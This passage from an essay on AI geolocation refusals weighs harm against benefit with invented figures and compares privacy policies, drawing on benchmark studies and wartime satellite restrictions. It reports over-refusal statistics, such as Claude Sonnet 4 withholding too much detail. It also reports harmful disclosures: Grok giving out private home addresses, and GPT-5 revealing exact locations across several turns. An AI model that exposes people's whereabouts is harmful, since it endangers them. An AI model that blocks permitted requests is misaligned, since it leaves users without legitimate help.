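| Who is sought | An official at a public event | A private person, or anyone in hiding |
| Precision | A country or large city | A building |
| Currency | A place the person has left | A place where they are, or will return |
| The model's work | Repeating one published fact | Combining many facts into a new one |
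| The user's authority | Evidence of consent or a lawful role | No evidence, or signs of hostility |

Whether a fact is still current depends more on how long that kind of fact stays true than on how old it is. A platoon's position may be out of date by evening, while a home address can stay correct for years. When Grok gave out home addresses for 17 private people, ten of the addresses were still current.

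The model's work matters because it can weaken practical obscurity. Repeating the substation's address saves an enemy officer a minute, but working out Irena's street from her snow picture and her complaint about the fair gives him information that nobody has published.

The user's authority is the hardest of the five to establish. Anthropic tells its model that it usually can't verify what users say about themselves, but that the reasons they give can still make an innocent explanation more or less likely. It adds that a user who lies to get help takes on some of the responsibility for any harm. That affects who is blamed afterwards, but it doesn't protect the person whose address the user now has.

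### A rule for weighing harm against benefit

The five features show which requests are riskier, but not when the risk is high enough to refuse. One simple approach is to compare the harm that a refusal would prevent with the benefit that it would destroy. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × v × B

where

- p is the share of people sending the request who would use the answer to hurt someone
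- u is the share of those harmful users who would fail without the model
- H is the average harm that one of them would do
- v is the share of the other users who have no other way to get the answer
- B is the average benefit to one of those users.

The identity of the person sought and the precision and currency of the information mainly affect H. The user's authority affects p. If the model has to combine many facts, both u and v tend to rise, because neither a stalker nor a small human rights group can easily do that work by hand.

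Here are two cases. All the percentages are invented.

| | Private person's home address | City in a holiday photograph |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 0.1% |
| u | 20% | 5% |
| v | 5% | 50% |
| Harmful users stopped, per 100,000 requests | 200 | 5 |
| Other users left without an answer, per 100,000 | 4,950 | 49,950 |
| Refusing pays if H is more than | about 25 times B | about 10,000 times B |

Most people with a good reason to want someone's address can ask that person or a mutual friend, so v is low in the first case. In the second case, a tourist who has forgotten where she took a picture may have nobody to ask.

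Most people would probably agree that helping a stalker reach his victim is more than 25 times as bad as making someone find another way to return a wallet. The holiday photograph case is harder to judge. A murder is far more than 10,000 times as bad as not remembering the name of a seaside town, but H is an average over harmful users, most of whom don't commit murder.

The two sides are easier to compare in dollars. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a death counts as a $10 million loss and we ignore all lesser harms. If one in 1,000 of the people that a refusal stops from getting an address would have killed someone, H is $10,000. If the address is worth $50 to an innocent user, refusing prevents more harm than it causes once H is over about $1,240, so the model should refuse.

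For the photograph, a city is less useful to a killer than an address, so suppose that one in 10,000 would have killed someone. H is then $1,000. If the answer is worth $1 to a tourist, refusing is better only when H is over about $10,000, so the model should answer. If the answer is worth only ten cents, the expected harm and benefit are about equal, and if it is worth less than that, refusing is better.

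### The numbers nobody has

AI companies could estimate p from their own records, but their threat reports describe individual operations and don't give the share of requests that were harmful. Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly, so it can't supply u. Estimating v would require asking legitimate users what they did after a refusal. H and B are partly moral judgements, so better data wouldn't settle them.

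These gaps can change the threshold a great deal. If p for the home address were 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would rise from about 25 to about 250. If u were also ten times lower, it would be about 2,500, and many people might then want the model to answer. The rule is therefore better for ranking requests than for deciding a single one. In the invented cases, the threshold for the photograph is about 400 times that for the address, so the ranking would stay the same despite fairly large errors in the inputs.

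Safety tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests can make refusals look better than they are. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image to a request affects refusals, found that the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 23 to 51 percentage points on three models, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by only 5 to 18 points. It notes that comparing these changes directly assumes equal numbers of each kind of request, when real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, even the most favourable combination of those figures would mean refusing about 2,280 more harmless requests to prevent 18 harmful answers.

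The rule also leaves out some moral considerations. The user benefits, but the harm falls on someone who took no part in the conversation. Anyone who thinks Irena has a right not to be exposed for other people's convenience would refuse well below the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes want a refusal even when u is close to zero. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should not calculate the volume of a sphere for a self-described bomb-maker, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Anthropic wants its model to hesitate over step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them freely would be out of character. By the same reasoning, a model should refuse to give a man his ex-wife's address if he says he wants to frighten her, even if the address is in the phone book.

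### When the facts are already public

One objection to refusing is that the facts are already public, so a stalker could look them up himself. If so, u is close to zero and refusing achieves almost nothing.

Sherman replies that digitising paper records and linking them to names "fundamentally changes the risks to individuals". This is a strong argument against data brokers but a weaker one against chatbots, which came later. Grok's answers cited a broker for at least some of the home addresses, so a stalker could probably have found those addresses without Grok.

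A better reply is that easy access lowers v as well as u. If a stalker can find the address in a minute, so can someone returning a wallet, and that person loses little when a model refuses. Halving both u and v in the home address case leaves the threshold at about 25. Public availability weakens the case for refusing only if it helps harmful users more than innocent ones. It may sometimes do so, because a stalker will pay a broker and keep trying, while someone returning a wallet may give up.

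The objection is most convincing for a single fact published for strangers to use, such as a press office's phone number, and least convincing when the model has to combine facts, because the combined answer was never public. If privacy means contextual integrity, moving a fact out of the setting where it was shared can wrong someone, however easy the fact was to find.

### When someone else will help anyway

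A related objection is that a user who gets a refusal will try another model. Sabin reported that some of the people Anthropic blocked did so.

Anthropic's photograph test suggests that if Mythos Preview refused everyone and every harmful user switched to the open-weight Kimi K3, those users would lose at least roughly 30% of the near-exact answers Mythos Preview would have given them.

That shows that "others will help anyway" was an exaggeration for this task in September 2026. It isn't an estimate of u, because some users would find the place by hand and others wouldn't install K3. It also won't hold if open models catch up.

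The value of one company's refusal also depends on what other companies do. One chatbot's refusal achieves little if nine others answer, but if all ten refuse, a jealous husband has to find and run an open model. Each company could use the other nine as an excuse to answer, and then none would refuse.

### When a model can't judge intent

The rule requires only an estimate of how many of the people who send a particular message, after a particular conversation, are dangerous. It can therefore apply even though a model can't read a user's mind and OpenAI generally wants its models to assume good intentions when they are unclear.

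The conversation can change that estimate considerably. In another invented example, 1% of the users who ask for a private person's address are dangerous. Before asking, 30% of the dangerous users complain bitterly about that person, but only 0.3% of the others do.

- Of the users who complain, about half are dangerous. With the earlier values of u and v, refusing pays if H is more than a quarter of B.
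- Of the users who don't complain, 0.7% are dangerous. The threshold rises only from about 25 to about 35.

Hostility is therefore a strong reason to refuse, but a calm conversation is only a weak reason to answer. A careful stalker can also hide his anger, so calm users may be more dangerous as a group than estimated.

Most refusals will still affect innocent people. Anthropic suggests that when a request is almost always harmless, the model can decline without judgement and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm.

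### Five simpler rules

Developers can't measure these inputs for every request, and they need rules they can train a model to follow. Five candidate rules come up often. Each protects somebody but gives a bad result in at least one realistic case.

**A blanket ban on geolocation** requires no judgement about people or motives, and it denies a stalker even the name of a town. It fails when a video shows a massacre, because a human rights group may need to know where the killing happened.

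Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, roughly illustrates the drawbacks of a very cautious policy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked models about the 1,200 photographs in the VLM-GeoPrivacy test. The photographs were selected mainly because they showed people, protests, private spaces or personal information.

| Model | Too much detail | Too little | Matched people's judgement |
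|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% |

No model did better than o3, which matched people's judgement about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well but made very different mistakes. Caution had mostly led to unhelpful answers in place of harmful ones.

Telling a model to be careful can also make it withhold too much. When Chen and colleagues added a privacy policy to the instructions of four small models, all four gave too much detail less often but too little detail more often. For Llama 3.2, answers with too much detail fell from 41% to 24%, while answers with too little rose from 21% to 41%. Their method of steering the model's internal activity reduced both errors, to 28% and 18% respectively. This suggests that better judgement can reduce both errors at once, which general caution can't,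 although steering still left many mistakes.

Under a **consent rule**, a model locates a person only if that person agrees. This gives control to the person at risk, and it lets Irena check what her own photographs reveal. But it also blocks investigations of officers who ordered massacres, since they won't consent, and searches for abducted children, who are unable to. A violent husband can also claim that his wife asked him to come, and the model can't check with her.

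Photographs can also show people in the background who may not know the picture exists. Yang and colleagues put 31% of their photographs in a category for background bystanders. The share is probably lower in ordinary albums, because the researchers were looking for sensitive pictures, but the photographer's consent still doesn't cover these people.

A model could **cap the precision** of its answers, naming the city but never the street. This would still help a reporter check whether a video comes from the right country, without giving a stalker an address. The cap also seems fairly easy to enforce. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary models with suitable instructions detected leaks of a country or city as well as specially trained ones did. Accurately moderating finer details, such as the name of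 a restaurant, appeared to require special training.

The cap fails for small villages, because naming a hamlet of 40 people is almost as good as giving Irena's address, while naming a city of 500,000 reveals little about where she lives. A cap based on population would be better. For example, it could require any area the model names to have at least 50,000 people. That still wouldn't protect a woman who is hiding which city she moved to, and the answers it allowed would be useless to an investigator who needs to identify a building.

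A cap also has to apply to the whole conversation. Yang and colleagues looked at photographs whose owners apparently hadn't meant to share a location. GPT-5 gave an exact place for 47.5% of them after a single question and 91.8% over several turns.

A developer can choose how precisely a model gives a location by applying the decision rule to each added level of detail. Narrowing a location from the country to the city may help many tourists and few stalkers, but the reverse may be true of narrowing it from the street to the building. The model can stop where the next step would do more harm than good.

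**A ban on sharing live whereabouts** separates many dangerous requests from legitimate ones, because most missile strikes and ambushes need a current location, while most war crimes investigations concern the past. It fails when people return to the same place. Amy Boyer's killer waited at her workplace, and a rule that covers only where someone is now would have allowed him to ask where she worked. The rule also blocks a rescuer looking for someone trapped in a building.

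A fixed delay is a stricter version. Planet Labs, a US satellite company, used one during the 2026 war with Iran. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it first delayed new images of the Gulf region by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and expanded it to cover all of Iran, and on 4 April it made the restriction indefinite.

A longer delay in releasing an image makes it less useful both for aiming a weapon and for checking a government's claims. With a 14-day delay, images of Minab from the day of the strike would have appeared on 14 March, a week after President Trump blamed Iran. No delay makes an image of a permanent building harmless, because the building will still be there when the image is released.

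**Access by verified role** gives the model better evidence about the user, and would let a war crimes investigator get an exact answer that a stranger couldn't. It fails for the parents of a man held in a secret prison, because they have no professional role to verify.

Planet's restrictions show another weakness. During its indefinite hold, the company could still release images case by case if it considered them mission-critical or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that the US government had requested the hold. A journalist investigating an American strike might therefore have had to ask Planet for images it was withholding at the American government's request. Planet may have handled journalists'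 requests fairly, but a reporter would have had good reason to worry that it would not.

A sensible policy would combine parts of these rules. A model could refuse to give anyone a precise, current location for a person who hasn't made it public, answer questions about the past freely, and give a less precise answer when it is unsure. Verified users could get exceptions, and families could have a separate route, perhaps through a tracing service. This would still produce mistakes, but fewer than any of the five rules would on its own.

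### Does refusing take sides in a war?

Planet's policy openly favoured one side, aiming to stop adversaries from using its images to target "allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians". It is less clear how much this hampered Iran, because some space specialists told Al-Monitor (2026) that Iran could be getting commercial images anyway, including through US adversaries. If so, u was low for Iran, while v may have been high for journalists, who had few other ways to see inside the country. But even a short delay could have reduced the images' military value.

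An AI developer could treat the two sides alike by refusing to reveal where any general is sleeping. Someone could still object that this helps the stronger side, because a poorly equipped army might need a chatbot to find an enemy commander, while a state with satellites and spies doesn't.

That is true, but answering everyone would also favour one side, whichever army is harder to find from open sources. A country that censors the internet and punishes soldiers for posting would gain an advantage over one whose soldiers share their running routes. Neither policy affects both sides equally, so the objection doesn't show that answering is neutral.

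Developers can at least be consistent. A tester could check this by submitting the same requests about both armies, changing only the nationalities, and comparing the answers. Passing that test wouldn't make Anthropic or OpenAI neutral, because both can approve some governments for uses that their public rules forbid. An enemy commander might therefore reasonably see an even-handed public chatbot as a small part of what either company does.

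### Leaders who deserve to be found

Some people would make an exception for a leader responsible for mass killing. If finding him would end a war or bring him to trial, they might count it as a large benefit rather than a harm. The argument has moral force, and a leader who commands forces may be a lawful target under the law of war.

A model can't give the answer only to people who would use it well. The courts, police forces and armies that could arrest him or lawfully attack him rarely depend on a public chatbot, so v is close to zero for them. Almost everyone else couldn't arrest him, check who was in the building with him, or call off an attack. The strike that killed Khamenei reportedly also killed his daughter-in-law and granddaughter, even though a state with extensive intelligence planned it.

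A developer would also need to decide which leaders deserve it. In most wars, many people on each side believe the other side's leader does. A developer that accepted this reason would have to let its model help find both leaders, or choose a side by accepting the reason from only some users.

The argument is much stronger when the purpose is to establish what a leader did. Suppose old footage shows a president visiting a base two days before soldiers from that base carried out a massacre. Working out where the visit was filmed could help prove that he knew about the plan, and it wouldn't reveal where he is today.

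### Seven requests

People can often agree on such judgements. When two annotators labelled the same 200 photographs for Yang and colleagues, their agreement on the right level of detail was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had trained with written guidelines that told them to withhold by default the location of children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events. People without those guidelines would probably agree less.

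In the table below, "firm" means the verdict should hold under a wide range of assumptions about p, u and v. "Disputed" means reasonable people could disagree.

| Request | Best response | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president's published schedule | Answer | Officials released it for public use | Firm |
| A president's current shelter | Refuse | Precise, live and secret | Firm |
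| A general's past posting | Answer | The general has left | Firm |
| The hotel where a reporter is staying | Refuse | A civilian's current location | Firm |
| A soldier's family home | Refuse | Relatives live there too | Firm |
| A missing relative | Give limited help | Nobody can verify the story | Disputed |
| An undated battlefield photograph | Name the region, and more if the picture is old | Troops may still be there | Disputed |

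Voters, reporters and protesters all use the president's published schedule, and an attacker can read it too. A model should be more careful if someone asks it to combine the schedule with road closures and old videos to predict where the president's car will stop. Refusing to locate the president's shelter is the clearest case in the table, because almost no innocent user needs to know where it is.

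Investigators often need to establish which unit an officer commanded, and where it was, when a crime took place. A stranger can do little harm with the location of a headquarters that the general left three years ago. A refusal would be easier to defend if his family still lived on the base.

Refusing to locate a reporter hardly affects her editor and colleagues, because they can phone her. The people who most need a chatbot to find her are those she hasn't told where she is. Once she has left the country, naming the hotel where she stayed is usually harmless, unless local staff who helped her still work there.

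Refusing to find the soldier's family home can be defended. Even where an army could lawfully attack him there, a private user can't properly weigh the harm to his family. Someone who wants him prosecuted doesn't need the address either, because the police can find him.

Suppose a woman uploads the last photograph of her sister and says that her sister has disappeared. With invented inputs of p = 5%, u = 50% and v = 50%, the rule favours refusing only if the harm H is more than 19 times the benefit B. But B could be very large, because finding the sister may save her life. If the worst harm and the greatest benefit are each a human life, the rule seems to favour answering.

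Someone who works with abuse survivors might object that 5% is far too low, because a violent husband would tell exactly this story. At p = 30%, refusing is better if H is more than about 2.3 times B. They might also argue that most missing adults who left by choice are in no danger until somebody finds them, which makes the average benefit much smaller than saving a life. No published figure settles either point.

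The developers' guidance doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic warns its model never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. OpenAI has one fundamental rule against disclosing private information and another for preventing imminent harm, and tells its model to default to inaction when such rules conflict. A model that saw this request as such a conflict might therefore do nothing.

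Limited help seems the best compromise. The model could explain how to report the disappearance, help the woman list when and where people last saw her sister, and suggest a tracing service. If the family fears that the government is holding her, the model could point the family to an independent organisation. This protects a woman in hiding, but it may be too slow for one who has been kidnapped, and her parents could reasonably find it unacceptable.

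An undated photograph of soldiers beside a damaged bridge might be years old or only hours old. Finding its exact location could help show which unit fired on civilians, but if the soldiers are still there, it could also help someone shell them.

Evidence of when a picture was taken would resolve many of these cases. If the picture appeared in a news report two years ago, a model with web search could confirm that and then answer precisely. The date is easier to check than a user's claim to be an investigator, and checking it works for people without credentials. This approach fails if the picture shows something permanent that troops still use, such as a bunker.

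When nobody can establish the date, the disagreement is mostly about u. Someone who thinks armies already know where the front line runs will expect a refusal to save few soldiers and delay many investigators, while someone thinking of a militia with a few rockets and no analysts will expect it to save more lives. Naming only the region is a reasonable default, but a group with thousands of undated videos would still have most of the work to do.
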